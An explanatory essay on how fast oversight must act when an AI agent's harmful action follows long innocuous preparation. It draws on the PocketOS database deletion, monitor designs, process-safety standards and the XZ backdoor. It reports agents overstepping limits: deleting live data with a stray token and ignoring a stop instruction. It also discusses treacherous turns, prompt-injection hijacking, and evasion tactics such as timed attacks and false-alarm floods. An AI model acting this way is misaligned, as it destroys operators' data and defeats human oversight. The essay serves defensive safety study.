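# How fast oversight must respond when an AI agent's harmful action follows long harmless-looking preparation

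## How agents act and where monitoring can intervene

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software and maintain servers, often with access to live data, and the work is usually harmless. Overseeing an agent means watching its steps and stopping it before it does damage. People do some of this, and monitors do the rest. Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that examine an agent's steps and flag or block some of them.

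An agent may work innocuously for hours or months and then delete a database or send a payment in seconds. Human review alone cannot stop such an action if a person needs minutes to respond and the earlier steps gave nobody a reason to be watching. These conditions do not always hold, because some harmful acts are slow or reversible, some preparation looks suspicious, and a person who is already watching may react faster than one who must first be alerted.

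### From a model's output to an effect

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which developers call a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The scaffold sends the model the request, a list of the tools it may use and a record of the task so far. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, for instance the command line and the command to run there. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The scaffold reads the call, checks it against any permission rules the engineer has set, and passes it on. The operating system then starts a program, which may contact a server in another company's data centre that checks the credentials sent with the request and carries it out. The output returns along the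 same path, the scaffold adds it to the record, and the model runs again. A long task can repeat this loop thousands of times.

The full record of steps, with the model's written reasoning where that is available, is the agent's trajectory. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, a design for a monitor that predicts trouble, write a trajectory as

v₀ –a₁→ v₁ –a₂→ v₂ → …

where each v is a state of the agent and its surroundings and each a is an action. Harm is one of the states, such as the state in which a database no longer exists. Oversight can only act on the arrows, and it has to act on one that comes early enough.

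### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database those firms depended on. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (post date from the Cape Argus, 2026).

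The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system that engineers use for testing. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the same volume. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had finished long before then.

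The nine-second figure relies on Crane's account. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives no duration but confirms the request and the stray token, and concedes that a deletion sent this way ran immediately and could not be undone. Whether the true figure was two seconds or thirty makes little difference to a human reviewer.

The loss was less final than Crane feared when writing about it. Railway keeps separate offsite disaster backups and recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The deletion therefore did not take the database past its point of no return, the moment after which no available intervention can prevent the harm. It still caused some harm. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage, and Crane spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment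 records and emails while rental customers stood at the counters.

The case is a modest example of long preparation, since the agent had been doing an ordinary job and nobody has suggested that it was waiting for a chance to do harm. But it follows the same pattern, because the agent took a series of unremarkable steps and then did all the damage with one call.

### Before the call runs

A check at this stage must pass before a tool call takes effect. The monitor receives the proposed call with its arguments, the trajectory so far and perhaps the model's reasoning. Its alert usually goes either to the scaffold, which blocks the call without human involvement, or to the user at the keyboard, who gets a request for approval.

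A monitor can block an agent's call only if the software holds the call until the monitor decides. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes points where the software holds an operation until it receives a verdict from points where it only reports the operation and lets it proceed. Such a report doesn't block the call, even if it arrives before the call runs.

Ferrando also proves when such a check is enough. Every effect that an agent completes will be safe provided that

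- every effect passes through a check of this kind;
- checks and effects happen strictly in order, so that the check works from what has really happened so far;
- the check rejects every unsafe call;
- a rejection, or a breakdown of the check itself, really does block the call.

The proof is a short induction. The starting state is safe because nothing has happened, a blocked call changes nothing, and a call that goes through is safe by assumption. The result is nearly trivial, but its conditions are useful because they amount to a list of the ways a check can fail. In the PocketOS case, the first condition failed. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its request directly to the programming interface, where no delay applied.

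A check on the agent's own command line would have been better placed, because the request went out as a typed command containing the word "volumeDelete". Even there the check might have lacked the information to judge it. Ferrando states the requirement formally. Write obs(τ) for what the monitor receives from a history τ, and b(τ) for the correct answer to the question the monitor has to settle. An exact monitor exists only if

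obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for all histories that can occur. If two histories look the same to the monitor and one is safe while the other is not, no cleverness in the monitor will separate them. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of characters, and nothing in the string distinguishes a test volume from the live database. A monitor with only the command to go on could have refused all deletions, at the price of refusing legitimate ones, or it could have guessed. The agent itself guessed, according to the explanation it produced afterwards. (Such explanations are more generated text and deserve caution as evidence of why a model did something.)

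A monitoring system also needs a rule for what happens when a monitor is slow. In Ferrando's design, each monitor has a deadline. If the deadline passes without a usable verdict, a system that fails open lets the call through, and one that fails closed stops it. Failing open keeps the agent productive, but a harmful call can go through whenever the monitor misses its deadline.

### While it runs and after it has run

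Some calls take long enough to interrupt. Copying a large archive or training a model takes hours, during which a monitor can follow partial output, network traffic and the load on the machine. The alert goes either to an engineer on duty or to software that can kill the process. In nine seconds, only the software has time to act, and even that may fail, because killing a program on the agent's machine does not cancel a request that a distant server has already accepted. Similarly, when one agent hands work to another, receiving progress updates from the remote agent gives no control over it, as Ferrando points out.

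Telling the agent to stop is even weaker. Crane's post describes a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to a Cursor agent. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug. Because the model may not comply with an instruction to stop, the scaffold or the operating system has to enforce the stop.

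Once a call has finished, a monitor has firmer evidence because the record holds the result as well as the request. Alerts at this stage tend to join a queue for security staff or whoever runs the agent, who can cancel the agent's credentials, shut it down or restore what it destroyed. When preparation is long, this review can still come before the harmful action, because each preparatory step is also a finished step. That weakens the usual complaint that after-the-fact review comes too late for the step it concerns. The PocketOS agent, for example, had to look for a token before it could delete anything, so a flag raised a moment after that search would still have come before the deletion. How useful the flag would have been depends on the intervention window, the time from the first usable sign of danger to the point of no return.

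Wang and colleagues build their monitor around that kind of early sign. They object that most monitors react only when an agent breaks a rule or is about to. In their example, a household robot puts water on to boil, then goes out to fetch a parcel, under a rule that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. Nothing is wrong for the first nine minutes, but the monitor needs to send the robot back during that time. Their monitor sorts situations into a small set of states (stove on or off, robot in the kitchen or out of it) and counts how often one state followed another in past runs. It uses these counts to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and steps in when this drops below a threshold. In driving scenarios, it provided up to about 16 seconds' warning without false alarms.

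The method needs experts who can specify in advance which states are unsafe, and past runs that resemble the dangerous situation. Both are available for stoves and road junctions. A coding agent that deletes a live database for the first time is a harder case, because the counts would contain no earlier deletion.

### At the end of the session

The last opportunity for monitoring comes after the agent has finished, when a human or automated reviewer can examine the whole trajectory. The reviewer can notice actions that look odd only in sequence, such as reading an access token in one place and using it much later in another. The findings go to staff at the company that deployed the agent or at the model's developer, who may read them the next day. They can narrow the agent's permissions or retrain the model, but they cannot prevent anything in the run that was reviewed. With an agent that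 runs for months, there may be no end of session at which to do this review.

Overseers can still sensibly review a great deal of work after it is done, provided the setting is low-stakes. *Low-Stakes Alignment*, a 2021 post by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a setting as low-stakes if no small set of decisions can do serious harm before overseers have time to react. Overseers can then notice mistakes after they happen and correct the model, so what matters is how the model behaves on average over long periods. An agent that drafts replies for a person to send is roughly in this position, but an agent with an access token that gives it power over a live database could do serious harm before anyone reacts, even if it behaves well on average.

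Delaying the harm can meet the condition, as can speeding up oversight. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its dashboard. If the same agent made the same request now, there would be two days to undo it.

### The treacherous turn, and why intent is optional

The best-known account of sudden harm after long good behaviour is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they could still shut it down or alter it. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it acts against them without warning. On this account, a long record of good conduct is poor evidence of good goals, since a hostile system and a friendly one would have the same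 record. In Ferrando's terms, the two histories give the monitor identical observations but call for different answers. The argument is strongest if the AI never reveals its goals, and real agents may well leave traces of theirs.

A model's own goals can produce this pattern, but it does not require a scheming AI. Plain error can also produce it, as at PocketOS, and so can an outsider who hijacks the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read while working. In a hijacking of this kind, everything the agent does before reading the instructions is honest preparation, but it still leaves the agent deep inside a system with working credentials.

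An overseer with seconds to stop a deletion can use the same block whatever the cause, so the cause hardly matters at that point. It matters a good deal for early warning. A monitor may notice a mistake in the making because an agent that blunders has no reason to hide its steps, but an agent that means harm may choose steps that look ordinary.

### How long the preparation can be

A few years ago, agents could not stay on task long enough for long preparation to be a practical concern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the change by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's first paper on the measure (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, and found that time horizons were doubling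 roughly every seven months. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to a press report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

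These are hours of human work, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 40-hour week of work in eight hours. Someone reading along at the pace of a person doing the job would fall behind within minutes.

The figures also somewhat overstate what agents can do, because the tasks are tidy and half the attempts fail. Faisal cites calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from internal company data, in which the horizon for real work at 80 per cent reliability was about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Horizons this short suggest that an agent can't be relied on to do a week's work alone. They are less reassuring for an overseer, because an agent can do damage without succeeding at its task, as the one at PocketOS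 did when it was stuck.

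## The time available and the time a response takes

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the company's founder raised the alarm within ten minutes. Neither figure determines whether anyone could have prevented the loss, which depends on when the first usable warning appeared and how long afterwards a stop would still have helped. Both the warning and the last moment when a stop would help can fall well outside the nine seconds.

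### Four moments and the times between them

Let a be the moment when the harmful action starts and c the moment when the harm is complete. Let s be the first usable sign of danger and p the point of no return. Then

execution time = c − a

intervention window = p − s

Response time also starts at s, and it ends when a stop takes effect. A sign is usable once it is in records the overseer can access and differs enough from ordinary work to justify a response, even if nobody has looked at it yet. The time until somebody looks counts towards the response time.

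The order of these moments varies. The first usable sign may come days before the harmful action or only after it. The point of no return often comes before the harm is complete, as when a server has accepted a request that nobody can cancel. It can also come before the harmful action starts. If an agent schedules a midnight deletion on a machine that nobody else can log into, the point of no return passes when the agent sets the timer, even though the data remains until midnight.

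The point of no return depends on which harm is being considered. At PocketOS, the outage became unavoidable when the hosting company's server accepted the request, but the data was still recoverable.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) mark nearly the same moments in recorded agent runs. For each unsafe run, an AI model labels the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. They use these labels to train a monitor that can let a proposed action run, ask for clarification or stop it. Before any risk is visible, the monitor is rewarded only for letting the action run. Between the first sign of risk and the violation, asking for clarification earns twice the reward of stopping the action. At the last step where the harm can still be prevented, only stopping the action earns a reward. In their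 tests, a stop after that step counts as a miss.

They measure time in steps, which suits a monitor that holds each call until it reaches a verdict, because the agent waits for it. If the agent doesn't wait, a step may last a tenth of a second or an hour, so time has to be measured in seconds.

### The time condition

A response comes in time if

detection + queueing + decision + stopping ≤ intervention window

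Detection lasts from when the sign appears in the records until there is an alert, including any wait for the monitor's next check. Queueing is the time the alert waits behind other alerts. Decision is the time a person or automated system takes to read the alert and choose what to do. Stopping lasts from that choice until it takes effect, such as when the process is dead or the server refuses the agent's credential.

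Suppose a monitor flags a step after 2 seconds, the alert waits 4 minutes for a reviewer, the reviewer takes 90 seconds to assess it, and revoking the credential takes 10 seconds. The response time is 5 minutes 42 seconds. A monitor twice as fast would save one second. If software acted on the alert directly, the response would take about 12 seconds, but it would also act on every false alarm.

Stopping can take a large share of the total response time. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for agents, reports that the system's checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time. Its responses typically took about as long as the agent's work, because the system had to use tools to restore the environment. Some of that time goes to repair, which can continue after the danger has passed. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots controlled by AI models,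 Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that where milliseconds matter, the delay from a safety check can make a correct decision useless.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, since the monitor must also correctly tell unsafe runs from safe ones. The larger of the two StepSafe monitors failed to intervene by the last preventable step in 21.7 per cent of unsafe runs, and it interrupted about a quarter of safe ones. ShieldAgent, a rival monitor in the same comparison, let only 4.7 per cent of unsafe runs through, but it also interrupted 65 per cent of safe runs, so a company that deployed it would probably soon switch it off.

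### The same rule in process plants and cars

Engineers in other industries already design to this condition. In refineries and chemical plants, the standard IEC 61511 governs automatic safety functions, each built from a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reproduces the standard's 2003 guidance, gives the example of closing a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. The time available is called the process safety time. EEMUA, an engineering users' association, defines it in *Process safety time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

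Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for safety engineers, writes the requirement as

sensor time + logic time + final-element time < process safety time − possible trip delay

where the trip delay allows for error in the setting at which the function triggers. The terms on the left correspond to detection, decision and stopping. Queueing is missing because nothing stands ahead of an automatic trip. Where a function relies on an operator, the 2003 guidance counts everything the operator needs as part of it, including the alarm and the shutdown switch.

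Sources differ on when to start counting. The official definition starts at the failure, but Dearden starts when the process reaches the trip setting, because nobody may know when the failure began. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, likewise separates the full process safety time from the part that remains after the trip setting. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, engineers call the official definition only partly helpful for setting response limits and describe drafting a new term for that purpose, "maximum equipment response time".

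With agents, it is even harder to say when a failure began. The PocketOS agent's failure could have begun with its first wrong guess about the credential, its search for a token, or the deletion itself. If the response window starts at the first usable sign, there is no need to decide which of these was the beginning.

Two other points in the guidance also apply well to AI agents. A trip setting has to lie outside the normal operating range but far enough below the hazardous value to leave time for the response. A slower response therefore needs an earlier alarm, and if the response is slow enough, the alarm has to sound during normal operation. The guidance also warns against counting a second safety system as protection if it would detect the danger too late. If a vessel has both a pressure sensor and a level sensor, the pressure may already have passed its limit by the time the level looks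 high. Similarly, a monitor that reads network traffic adds little protection against a deletion if the traffic records arrive a minute afterwards.

Carmakers use the fault-tolerant time interval. According to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out how engineers divide it:

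fault detection time + fault reaction time = fault handling time < fault-tolerant time interval

The reaction ends when the system reaches a safe state. Spreading a function over many components adds delay, and moving it onto one central computer removes some of that delay but creates a single point of failure. Designers of agent oversight face the same choice when they decide whether to send alerts through several services or one.

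A car's electronics also run some checks only at intervals, so a fault can go unnoticed for almost the whole time between checks. Texas Instruments (2023) therefore tells designers to run checks often enough that the chip can detect a fault and reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant interval. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's log every five minutes can miss a harmful action for almost five minutes, however quickly it reads.

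*A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies these intervals to deliberate attacks, measuring them from the start of the attack. Rearranging the system's software containers, one part of the reaction, took up to 1.71 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 51 metres in that time.

The car industry's numbers are less certain than the formula makes them look. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose marking its start with a threshold on a score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed and other conditions. Nobody has an equivalent score for agents, and identifying the point of no return often means guessing what a remote server will do.

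### Why the slowest responses matter most

Safety engineers compare the longest time a response could take with the shortest time available for it. A Siemens manual, *Configuring the safety program*, tells plant designers always to assume the maximum response time. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* defines response time as the worst case in the presence of errors and failures.

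Two teams with the same average response time can miss the intervention window at different rates. Suppose one team responds to every alert in 60 seconds. Another responds in 30 seconds 95 per cent of the time, but takes ten and a half minutes the other 5 per cent. Both average 60 seconds. If the window is two minutes, the first team never misses it, while the second misses it in one incident out of 20 on average. Over 20 incidents, the second team has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one miss. If the harm is irreversible, one miss may be enough, and quick responses to the other incidents don't offset it.

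The key measure is therefore the probability that the response time exceeds the window, which average speed affects only indirectly. *StepShield* (2026) scores monitors using windows of different lengths. An AI judge intervened in time in 34 per cent of rogue runs when the window was one step, 59 per cent at three steps and 91 per cent at ten, so its reliability depends heavily on how soon the harm follows. It also raised false alarms on 36 per cent of harmless runs.

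The arithmetic above is too optimistic because it assumes that slow responses happen by chance and are equally likely at any time. One cause often slows several stages together. For example, an outage can delay the monitor and fill the reviewers' queue. Unlike a faulty brake controller, a hostile agent, or an outsider directing one, might also choose when to act, waiting for a holiday or starting a flood of false alarms first.

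Responses may also slow down as a system ages. Plant engineers commonly keep the response below half the process safety time, and Dearden explains that this margin allows for valves that stick and sensors that foul. Over ten years, it covers a response time that grows by about 7 per cent a year, compounded. Monitoring of AI agents can slow down too, because queues lengthen as a company runs more agents, and a monitor that reads the whole trajectory has more to read as the run goes on.

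A human response has no maximum time, because the reviewer may never see the alert. To apply the engineers' rule to people, a company has to set a maximum, for instance with a timer that pauses the agent if nobody answers.

### The states from which harm is unavoidable

Control theory describes the point of no return through reachability, the study of which states a system can get to from which others. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply it to language models. Their central object is the "backward reachable tube",

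B = { z₀ : for every control u in U, there is a time τ in [0, T] at which z_τ is in F }

Here z₀ is the current state, z_τ is the state at a later time τ, F is the set of failures, U is the set of available controls, and T is how far ahead the analysis looks. B contains every state from which the system will reach a failure no matter what anyone does. The point of no return is the moment when the system enters B.

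A car shows how this set depends on the speed of the response. Suppose it travels at v = 30 metres per second towards an obstacle and can brake at b = 7.5 metres per second squared. Once the brakes are fully on, it needs v²/2b = 60 metres to stop. If the driver or the software takes R seconds to apply them, a collision is unavoidable whenever the distance to the obstacle is less than

vR + v²/2b

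An automatic system that responds in 0.2 seconds needs 66 metres to stop the car, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 105. At 80 metres, only the automatic system can still prevent the crash, although the car, the road and the brakes are the same. The point of no return for the brakes is 60 metres in both cases, but the slower the response, the further before that point the alarm must come.

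The same calculation works for an agent, with steps in place of metres. Suppose an agent takes one step every ten seconds, and a deletion becomes irreversible as soon as the agent sends the request. Software that responds in five seconds can wait until the step just before the deletion. A person who takes five minutes needs an alert 30 steps before the deletion, when the agent may still be reading error messages. With that response time, all 30 steps belong to the set from which harm is unavoidable.

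An agent's path is much harder to predict than a car's. Most agents that read an access token go on to do something harmless with it. An overseer who wants to guarantee safety has to assume the worst at each step, and so must stop the agent in many states from which it would probably have done no harm. The slower the response, the more ordinary work the overseer has to interrupt, just as a slow response can require a trip setting within the normal operating range.

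Karnik and Bansal's own monitor estimates whether a model left to itself will go on to write offensive text, and flags the states from which it will. They describe harm from these states as inevitable, but their system then steers the model away from it, so it is inevitable only if nobody acts. The flagged states therefore form a larger set than B. An overseer needs both sets, because there is still time to respond when a system enters the larger one but none once it enters B. Their method also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next word, which makes its future easier to predict than that of an agent that depends on replies from other systems.

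The set can grow even when the response gets no slower, because interventions can stop working. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a group of agents that runs deliveries. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send the vehicles. At first, a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checkers learn to keep old routes, and the repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its permissions. The supervisor can still withhold the routes, but vehicles now keep entering the region.

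Han and Boyle define the interventions that remain after a history h as

F_h = { J in J_auth(h) : Risk_h(J) ≤ ε and Service_h(J) ≥ u }

J_auth(h) is the set of interventions that the supervisor is allowed to use and can complete within the response budget. Risk is the worst-case probability of the forbidden effect, and service is the useful work that continues. Control lasts as long as F_h contains at least one intervention. The service requirement rules out switching everything off, which would satisfy any limit on risk.

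During long preparation, an agent can pass the point of no return without doing anything harmful. If a coding agent shares its access token with a helper agent so that the two can work in parallel, cancelling the first agent's session no longer stops access to the database. Staff may not know this, because the cancel button looks the same as before. Han and Boyle propose testing a replacement control before the old one stops working, and rechecking it whenever an update changes what agents can store or delegate.

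### Three cases with numbers

The table lists three harmful actions, with times measured from the start of each action. The nine-second figure comes from PocketOS, and the others are illustrative.

| Action | Time the action runs | First usable sign | Point of no return | Intervention window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a database with no other backup | 9 seconds | 9 seconds, in the record of the finished call | 0.2 seconds, when the server accepts the request | −8.8 seconds |
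| Transfer of 360 gigabytes to an outside server | 60 minutes | 2 minutes, in the network log | 60 minutes if only the full archive is useful to the recipient | 58 minutes |
| Payment that the bank can recall for a day | 2 seconds | 2 seconds, in the ledger | 24 hours | almost 24 hours |

In the deletion case, the window for after-the-fact review is negative because the first sign of the harmful step arrives 8.8 seconds after the loss is certain. A response time cannot be less than zero, so no reviewer or software doing after-the-fact review can respond in time, however fast it is.

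Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach the same result in a more general form. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, model a monitor that watches an AI system and may intervene while it runs. They prove that, for irreversible events, the probability of eventual catastrophe is the same under every monitoring policy and depends only on how often the irreversible action occurs. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept that action, and most of the conclusion follows from this assumption. The proof is useful because it shows what a defender has to change. If software holds the action until a check has passed, review can intercept it and the result no longer follows.

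An earlier warning sign also leaves more time to respond. If a monitor had been able to recognise danger in the agent's search for a token, a minute before the request, the window would have been 60.2 seconds. That is long enough for the 12-second automated response from the earlier example, but not for the response of 5 minutes 42 seconds.

The data transfer leaves more time to respond, but how much depends on what counts as harm. The agent sends 6 gigabytes a minute. Suppose the first sign appears after 2 minutes and a person takes another 17 minutes to stop the transfer. By then 114 gigabytes have gone. That may be acceptable if the recipient needs the complete archive. If the company can tolerate losing only a tenth of the data, the point of no return comes after 6 minutes, so the window is 4 minutes and the person is far too late. If the agent sends the customers' passwords first, the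 window may close before the network log shows anything unusual. If the agent copies the archive in one call rather than thousands, a reviewer who reads only finished calls would not see the transfer until it was over.

The payment is the quickest of the three actions but has by far the longest window, because the loss becomes final only when the recall period ends. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. It would call the payment compensable, because nobody can reverse it exactly but a further action can leave things in an acceptable state. It calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive.

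A daily ledger check can find a payment like this too late to recall it, even if the average response is fast enough. Suppose staff check the ledger every morning at nine and need three hours to investigate and recall a payment. The average wait for a check is 12 hours, so the average response takes 15 hours, well within the day available. But a payment made at 9.05 waits almost 24 hours for the next check, which leaves too little time to recall it. The same is true of all payments made in the first three hours after a check, or one in eight if payments arrive evenly around the clock. A second daily check, at nine in the evening, would cut the longest response to 15 hours, so staff could recall all of these payments in time.

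### The argument that human review alone is not enough

These cases make it possible to state precisely the argument that human review alone cannot stop a sudden harmful action after long innocuous work. It has four premises:

1. The harm completes faster than people respond.
2. The preparation gives no usable sign.
3. No training or staffing makes people fast enough.
4. Nobody can undo the harm.

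If the preparation gives no usable sign, the first sign comes no earlier than the start of the harmful action. If nobody can undo the harm, the point of no return comes no later than the end of the action, when the harm is complete. The intervention window is therefore no longer than the action's execution time. People take longer than that to respond and cannot be made fast enough, so they miss the window.

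The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A defender has considerable power to make some of the premises false, but doing so only removes the proof of failure. Someone still has to notice the danger and act in the time this makes available.

The speed of the harm is the easiest to change, because it is often a design choice. A hosting company can delay deletions, as Railway now does, and a network can limit how much data leaves in an hour. Software can also hold a risky call until a person approves it, so even a slow reviewer has time to prevent the harm. This is no longer human review alone, since the software stops the call and the person decides whether to release it. It also doesn't suit every task, because a robot arm about to strike someone cannot wait for approval.

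Defenders can often make harm reversible within their own systems. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, takes a snapshot of the affected files or database before any destructive action, so that a deletion found hours later can still be reversed. The snapshots must be stored where the agent cannot delete them, unlike the backups on PocketOS's own volume. Snapshots cannot undo the disclosure of a document that a stranger has already read. For irreversible actions outside the system, *Parallax* recommends human approval beforehand.

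Human response times have less room to improve. Practice and good alarms help, but a person still has to read the alert and decide what to do, while a server can accept a request in a fraction of a second.

Whether the preparation gives a usable warning depends on how the defender restricts access and what access the agent already has. If a company keeps production tokens out of ordinary files, an agent has to request one, and a monitor can examine the request. If the agent's normal job already includes that access, it makes no request, and its last step before the harm may be identical to thousands of harmless ones.

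## What the preparation reveals

The argument's second premise is that the preparation gives no usable sign of the coming harm. Whether a step is a sign depends on how much more often it occurs in dangerous runs than in harmless ones. Opening a project file is no evidence of danger if it is equally common in both. A step five times as common in dangerous runs is weak evidence, since harmless runs vastly outnumber dangerous ones. A step that breaks a well-chosen rule almost never occurs in harmless runs, so a single one can justify stopping the agent.

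Preparation can therefore be identical to honest work, weakly suspicious or against the rules. One run may contain all three.

### Preparation identical to honest work

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. After 3,000 genuine payments, it opens an invoice with a hidden instruction to send the money to a thief's account, and it obeys. Nobody could have foreseen the theft from the first 3,000 payments, because there was nothing wrong with them. The earliest sign is the invoice, which the agent reads a few seconds before it pays.

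An agent planning a treacherous turn could produce the same harmless-looking record, as could a remote worker hired under a false identity. Evidence of the agent's plan exists in its reasoning or inside the model, but a monitor that receives only tool calls cannot use it. To such a monitor, the preparation looks harmless however closely it checks the earlier steps.

### XZ Utils: two years of real maintenance

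XZ Utils is a compression package that many Linux systems include. In 2021 it had a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) reports that on 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless patch that added a file of settings for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in hindsight. Between April and June 2022, two strangers on the list complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet.

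Jia Tan could change the XZ Utils code directly by the end of 2022 and was building the project's official releases by March 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the project's test files and released a version containing it. The backdoor would have let anyone with the right private key run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's commits (recorded changes to its files), emails and GitHub activity. They date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024, about a month earlier than Cox does. In almost two and a half years of involvement, Jia Tan made only eight malicious commits. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, but mostly contributed documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux suspect that software produced the translations,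 and warn that language models could make it even easier to earn trust this way. Two years of preparation, which takes a person a lot of effort, may take little effort from someone running an AI agent.

The warning signs were that Jia Tan made a personal email address the project's default contact, tried to replace its test framework and put in an unusual amount of time. But Przymus and Durieux point out that enthusiastic, skilled volunteers often behave the same way.

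One such sign is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one new maintainer in 100,000 is an attacker, and strangers lobby for a newcomer's promotion 20 times as often when the newcomer is an attacker. When a project noticed such lobbying, the chance that the newcomer was an attacker would still be only about 1 in 5,000. Three independent signs of that strength would together raise the probability to about 7 per cent, and four to about 62 per cent. With XZ Utils, the signs were scattered across a mailing list, a settings page and databases of leaked email addresses, and nobody is known to have considered them together.

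Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins to a test system were using too much processing time. In the message that made the attack public, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a failed login takes 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The malicious code itself caused the delay, so the first sign that anyone acted on came from the attack, not the preparation. Freund still found the backdoor in time. He reported it 33 days after the release, when most Linux distributions had put it only into test versions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anybody used it. If the attack had done its damage within seconds of the release, the same discovery would have come a month too late.

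### Preparation that breaks a rule

A broken rule can give an earlier warning. In *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents handle customer-service requests at a simulated bank. One customer wants to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent leaves the amount out of the deposit request, so the deposit fails, and the account cannot close while the cheque is outstanding.

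Of 83 failed runs, 78 contained a wrong or missing required action. In 62 of those 78, the first such error came before the step where the run failed. The median gap was four required steps and the longest was 26, so an alarm at the first error would often have left time to step in.

These were ordinary mistakes, and the benchmark lists the required actions for each task. A monitor on a live system has no such list, so the company has to write rules in advance for jobs that nobody has done before, in a form that software can check. At PocketOS, software could have refused the deletion request by enforcing one simple rule, that an agent may use only the credentials issued for its task.

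However, an agent that intends harm and knows the rules can follow them until the harmful action itself, which leaves the monitor with weak evidence at most.

### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians study the use of weak evidence over time as quickest change detection. Observations follow one probability distribution up to some unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to raise the alarm soon after the change without raising too many false ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Applied to an agent, it works like this:

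1. For each action, divide its probability in a dangerous run by its probability in a harmless run, and take the natural logarithm. The result is positive if the action is more common in dangerous runs and negative if it is less common.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total has reached a threshold h.

In symbols, with p₁ for the dangerous distribution, p₀ for the harmless one and xₜ for the latest action,

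Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

Suppose agents read a credentials file in 2 per cent of their actions during ordinary work and in 10 per cent while preparing to do harm. Each read adds ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.61, to the total, and any other action subtracts about 0.09. If the threshold is 13.8, nine reads in a row would set off the alarm, as would more reads spread over a longer stretch.

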